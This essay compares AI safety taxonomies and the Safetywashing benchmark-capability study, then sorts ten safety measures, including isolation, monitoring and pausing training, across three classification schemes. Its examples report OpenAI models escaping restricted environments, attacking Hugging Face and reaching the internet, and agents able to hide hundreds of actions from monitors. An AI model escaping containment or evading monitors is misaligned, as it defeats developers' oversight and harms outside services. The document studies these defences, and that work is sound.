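Even with perfect labels, a count depends on which publications researchers search. In Silva and Oduro's collection, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Control, meaning work on keeping an untrustworthy AI from doing damage, has two papers in six years. The Shallow Review lists 22 pieces of control work from one year. It includes preprints and blog posts, whereas Silva and Oduro count only papers from the main programmes of conferences and give each paper one main topic. Much of the work on control appears outside those programmes, so a student who relied on their count might think that hardly anyone works on it.

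Totals also depend on how hard researchers looked and what they read. The Shallow Review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. Its team estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year, which would account for only 60 of the extra 500 links, and says that it searched harder. MIT's collection of advice to organisations had few alignment measures partly because of which documents its researchers had read.

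### When "safety" is another name for ability

Even if every coder classifies a paper as safety research, it may not make AI any safer than ordinary progress would have. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by asking whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, are simply the more capable ones.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical questions. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used each model's result on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking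 on each safety benchmark.

Spearman's correlation, the measure they used, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Scores on tests of whether people like a model's answers were highly correlated with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. Both were common measures of alignment. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40% as low. This comparison slightly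 overstates MT-Bench's link to ability, because a combined score contains less noise than a single test, but the benchmark clearly wasn't measuring something separate from ability. Many other safety benchmarks also had high correlations, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which would not.

They call the resulting danger safetywashing. A company could train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise and announce progress on alignment without having done any safety research.

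A property that correlates highly with ability can still be valuable. People are better off with a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason, though they would probably have got this improvement anyway. The correlation also doesn't show that ability causes the higher safety score. Companies that can afford to train the strongest models may also spend the most on making them behave well, which would raise both scores even if neither affected the other. A low correlation proves little too, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned marks by coin toss would have a correlation near zero.

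The figures are now out of date, since they cover models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3. Roytburg and Miller cite the result, as do Silva and Oduro, but neither pair repeats the measurement on newer models.

The study bears directly on Bostrom's split, because a common defence of alignment research is that capability is what an AI can do, while alignment is how well people can direct it. Ren and colleagues reply that many such distinctions are "distinctions without a difference". They are right about the benchmarks they tested, which could not separate alignment from capability. But if a very capable model could still pursue the wrong goal, the distinction is real and these benchmarks miss it. Ren and colleagues make much the same point about the rare failures that worry alignment researchers.

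The 2021 agenda, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, also worked on this study, excluded problems that better models would solve anyway. The study's result shows that sorting papers by the agenda's headings doesn't exclude them. A paper on pleasing users can go under "alignment" because of its topic, even if its only effect is to make the model more capable.

Silva and Oduro responded by keeping reliability out of the safety class, so that general improvements would not count as safety. Their rule still sorts work by topic, and the main lesson from Ren and colleagues is that topics are a bad guide. Ren and colleagues point to methods that made models considerably more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general, which is the kind of progress they want safety researchers to make. Silva and Oduro's rule would exclude some of that work from safety because it falls under reliability.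 Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and a taxonomy could record that correlation as a second label beside the topic.

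## How does each scheme sort the same ten safety measures?

None of the studies that counted research papers sorted the same items under both Bostrom's split and its rivals, so this section does that with ten safety measures. Each measure goes into one category of Bostrom's split, one of Sotala and Yampolskiy's three categories, and one of the four areas that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021. A measure has "no place" in a scheme if fitting it in would require stretching a definition. Sotala and Yampolskiy allow a proposal to belong to several categories, but this exercise picks one so that the measures can be counted.

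### The ten measures

Several of the examples come from OpenAI's work in 2026 on its model GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated agents from the internet during tests by using separate environments and restricting access to networks and tools. OpenAI also monitored the model's reasoning and actions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, the monitors followed Astra's chain of thought so they could stop the model if it moved towards high-risk activity. OpenAI says it also strengthened alignment training that summer, which includes training a model to follow instructions and refuse harm.

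OpenAI paused training twice, each time after its models got out of restricted environments. In July they hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports, and in September they reached the internet.

The first pause lasted two weeks and covered some of OpenAI's most advanced training, including some of Astra's. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it used the time to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

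OpenAI also limits who can use its models for advanced security work. In August, when it announced its concerns about Astra's cyber abilities, it split its Daybreak access programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives a wider group of organisations general models for tasks such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red provides specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for finding and confirming software flaws.

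AI can also help repair such flaws. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

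The examples for the other four measures come from research. Everitt and colleagues' 2018 review describes ways to make an AI accept shutdown, such as making it uncertain about its goals. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan includes removing dangerous abilities, which developers can try to do by leaving hazardous material, such as some virology, out of the training data. Safety researchers inspect models' internals with tools such as autoencoders. Developers can also train a model to resist manipulation by showing it examples of users' tricks, such as disguising a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel.

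In the table, a question mark shows a placement that someone could reasonably dispute.

| Measure | Classic split | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Four areas of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate agents from the internet during tests | Capability control | External | No place (?) |
| 2. Train the model to follow instructions and refuse harm | Motivation selection | Internal | Alignment |
| 3. Train it to accept shutdown | Motivation selection | Internal | Alignment |
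| 4. Remove hazardous knowledge from training data | Capability control | Internal (?) | Monitoring (?) |
| 5. Monitor its reasoning and actions | Capability control (?) | External | Monitoring |
| 6. Inspect its internals before release | Capability control (?) | External (?) | Monitoring |
| 7. Train it to resist manipulation by users | No place (?) | Internal | Robustness (?) |
| 8. Give advanced cyber functions only to vetted users | No place (?) | Societal (?) | No place (?) |
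| 9. Pause a training run | No place (?) | Societal (?) | No place |
| 10. Use AI to find and repair software flaws | No place (?) | Societal (?) | Systemic safety |

Training a model to refuse to do harm and training it to accept shutdown are the only two of the ten measures with an undisputed place in all three schemes. Both kinds of training shape what the model is inclined to do.

### Isolation, monitoring and inspection

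Isolation falls under boxing in Bostrom's scheme and confinement in Sotala and Yampolskiy's, but the 2021 agenda has no heading for it. It could go under systemic safety, which includes computer security, though that research is mainly about keeping intruders out rather than containing the model.

Astra's monitors count as capability control because they can stop the model, as a tripwire would. A monitor that only kept records would have no clear place in the classic split. Sotala and Yampolskiy put similar checks under confinement. One such check is to give several AGIs the same problem and compare their answers, since inconsistencies might reveal an attempt to deceive.

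Inspecting a model's internals is also a tripwire if a bad result stops the release, but it contributes to motivation selection if researchers use the result to correct the model's goals.

The survey has no heading for inspection. The closest match is the first link of Stuart Armstrong's chain of AGIs, in which people check a system themselves, and the survey lists that chain as external. One could also compare inspection with formal verification, which is internal, but inspectors report what they find and prove nothing. Inspection fits clearly under monitoring in the 2021 agenda, because Hendrycks and colleagues list predicting a model's capabilities from its weights alone as a research direction there.

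### Missing knowledge and manipulative users

Removing hazardous knowledge is a form of stunting, so it belongs under capability control. In the survey it fits best as an internal constraint, because a model that never learned hazardous virology lacks that knowledge wherever it runs. But Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a similar idea under confinement. An AGI that did not know people existed would be less likely to manipulate them, though useful for fewer tasks. By that example, removing knowledge would be an external constraint.

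The 2021 agenda puts preventing dangerous abilities under monitoring, although one way to prevent them, leaving data out of training, doesn't involve monitoring. Hendrycks' 2025 textbook instead puts the removal of dangerous knowledge under alignment.

Resistance to manipulation is the hardest measure to place in Bostrom's classic split. One view is that it has no place there. An honest bank clerk who hands money to a skilled fraudster needs to recognise fraud, not to have better motives or fewer abilities. The opposing view is that developers train a model to resist tricks much as they train it to refuse harmful requests. If a little flattery can make the model drop a refusal, its motive for refusing was weak, and strengthening that motive is motivation selection. Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them has a large effect on the count below.

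This measure belongs under robustness in the 2021 agenda because the training changes the model itself. Many other defences against the same tricks leave the model unchanged. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes classifiers and monitors that developers build on top of a model to prevent harm even if the model remains vulnerable. Such a filter would be an external constraint in the survey, and could go under monitoring in the 2021 agenda because it detects malicious use.

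### Access, pauses and repairs

Vetting users limits what strangers can do with the AI but leaves its abilities and motives unchanged, so it has no clear place in the classic split between capability control and motivation selection. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a different approach in June 2026, releasing a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. That approach is capability control if the safer version lacks a skill, and motivation selection if it has the skill but declines to use it.

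In the survey, vetting is societal because it is a decision about people, not a feature of an AGI's design. The fit is loose, since most of the survey's societal proposals are for governments or society at large, and Daybreak is one company's policy. Someone who stressed that the limit comes from outside the model would call it external. Vetting has no place in the 2021 agenda, because choosing customers is not machine-learning research. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest in discussing robustness, when they note that a system may be easier to defend if attackers can only query it, and only a limited number of times.

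Similar reasoning applies to pauses. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposed treaty under which states could temporarily prohibit dangerous research once experts agreed there was a reasonable level of concern. They also mention "fine-grained relinquishment", Ray Kurzweil's term for banning some dangerous aspects of a technology while general work continues. OpenAI's first pause resembled this, since the company continued smaller-scale training while delaying its largest run. But a company can end a self-imposed pause whenever it likes, so the societal label is less certain here.

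A pause could be classed as capability control because a model in a halted run can neither act nor improve, much as if a tripwire had shut it down. This fits the September pause fairly well, since one of OpenAI's research models had just escaped. It doesn't fit the earlier pause, which covered some of Astra's training even though OpenAI says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wanted time to improve its safeguards, so the table doesn't put pauses on either side of the classic split.

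Repairing software flaws fits clearly within the 2021 agenda, which suggests that future models could apply security patches themselves. It normally falls outside the classic split, because the software is part of the rest of the world. The Brotli flaw is a borderline case because OpenAI found it while testing its own restricted environments, so the repair may have strengthened a box as well as protecting the tool's other users.

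Software repair has no heading in the survey either, but it fits the societal idea of speeding up protective technologies. The Brotli flaw supports this placement. Developers corrected its root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. Finding a flaw therefore protects people only if somebody publishes the correction and users install it.

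### Counting the pairs

The ten measures form 45 pairs. Two schemes agree on a pair if both group the two measures together or both separate them. For example, the classic split and the survey both group isolation with monitoring, so they agree on that pair. The 2021 agenda has a place for monitoring but not for isolation, so it doesn't agree with the classic split on that pair.

Let a be the number of pairs that are together in the first scheme, b the number that are together in the second, and c the number that are together in both. The pairs that are apart in both number 45 − a − b + c. Adding the c pairs that are together in both gives the total number of agreements:

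Agreements = 45 − a − b + 2c

In the classic split, the four measures under capability control form six pairs, the two under motivation selection form one, and the four that fit neither category form another six, so a is 13. The survey groups 12 pairs together, 7 of which are also together in the classic split, so the two schemes agree on 45 − 13 − 12 + 14 = 34 of the 45 pairs, or 76%. The 2021 agenda groups 7 pairs together and shares 5 of them with the classic split, so it agrees with the classic split on 45 − 13 − 7 + 10 = 35 pairs, or 78%.

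Most of the agreement comes from pairs that both schemes put in different categories, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound. A useless scheme that gave each of the ten measures its own category would agree with the classic split on 32 pairs, or 71%.

The next table shows what happens when a disputed measure moves.

| Change | Classic split and survey | Classic split and 2021 areas |
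|---|---|---|
| None | 34 (76%) | 35 (78%) |
| Resisting manipulation is motivation selection | 39 (87%) | 36 (80%) |
| A pause is capability control | 29 (64%) | 34 (76%) |
| Removing knowledge is external in the survey | 40 (89%) | 35 (78%) |
| Removing knowledge is alignment in the 2021 areas | 34 (76%) | 31 (69%) |
| Resisting manipulation is motivation selection, and removing knowledge is external | 45 (100%) | 36 (80%) |

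With the original placements, the classic split is very slightly closer to the 2021 areas than to the survey. Moving resistance to manipulation alone makes the classic split closer to the survey. If the removal of knowledge is moved as well, the classic split and the survey group all ten measures identically. The societal category then holds exactly the three measures that have no place in Bostrom's scheme.

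The drop to 29 for pauses is partly artificial, because someone who thinks a pause restricts the AI would probably also call it an external constraint in the survey. If the pause moves in both schemes, the number of agreements returns to 34.

The count treats measures with no place in a scheme as one group, although they may have nothing else in common. If each formed its own group, the classic split's agreement with the 2021 areas would rise from 35 pairs to 42, while its agreement with the survey would stay at 34.

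Finally, the result depends on which ten measures are on the list. Bostrom classifies rewarding an AI for cooperating as capability control, but the survey classifies a similar arrangement as internal. If his reward tokens replaced the training pause, agreement between the classic split and the survey would fall from 34 pairs to 29. Other lists could raise or lower it, so these percentages illustrate how to compare schemes but don't establish how similar the schemes are.

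### What each reader would overlook

A research funder who used only the four areas of 2021 would overlook isolation, vetted access and pauses. Access rules and pauses need little machine-learning research, so leaving them out of a research budget may do no harm. Omitting isolation is more serious, because how well a sandbox holds against capable agents has become a research question. In OpenAI's tests after the September pause began, AI agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet.

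That question also involves monitoring, which the funder would see. OpenAI says its own tests of its defences did not reveal a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI systems for safety, found in a review earlier in 2026 that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A funder who paid for better monitors without testing the sandboxes would be studying only part of the protection.

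An engineer who used only the classic split would overlook resistance to manipulation, vetted access, pauses and software repair. Her model might be well confined and well-meaning, but she would have no plan for a user who tricked it and no reminder to decide in advance when to stop a training run. The survey has a place for all ten measures, but it groups refusing harm and removing knowledge as internal constraints, which could make them look interchangeable. They fail in different ways, because a user who talks a model out of refusing can get only the knowledge it still has.

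Of the ten measures, the survey's societal branch covers only access, pauses and software repair, but a law could also require several of the other seven. A legislator could easily miss these by treating that branch as the only part that concerns the law. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in the form such rules take, but its proposal shows how a technical safeguard can become a legal duty.

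US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A kill switch is more dependable if developers have trained the model to accept shutdown, and a legislator who read only the societal branch would miss that training. A legislator who used only the classic split would find it under motivation selection, but would miss rules on who may use dangerous functions, when training must stop and who must repair vulnerable software.
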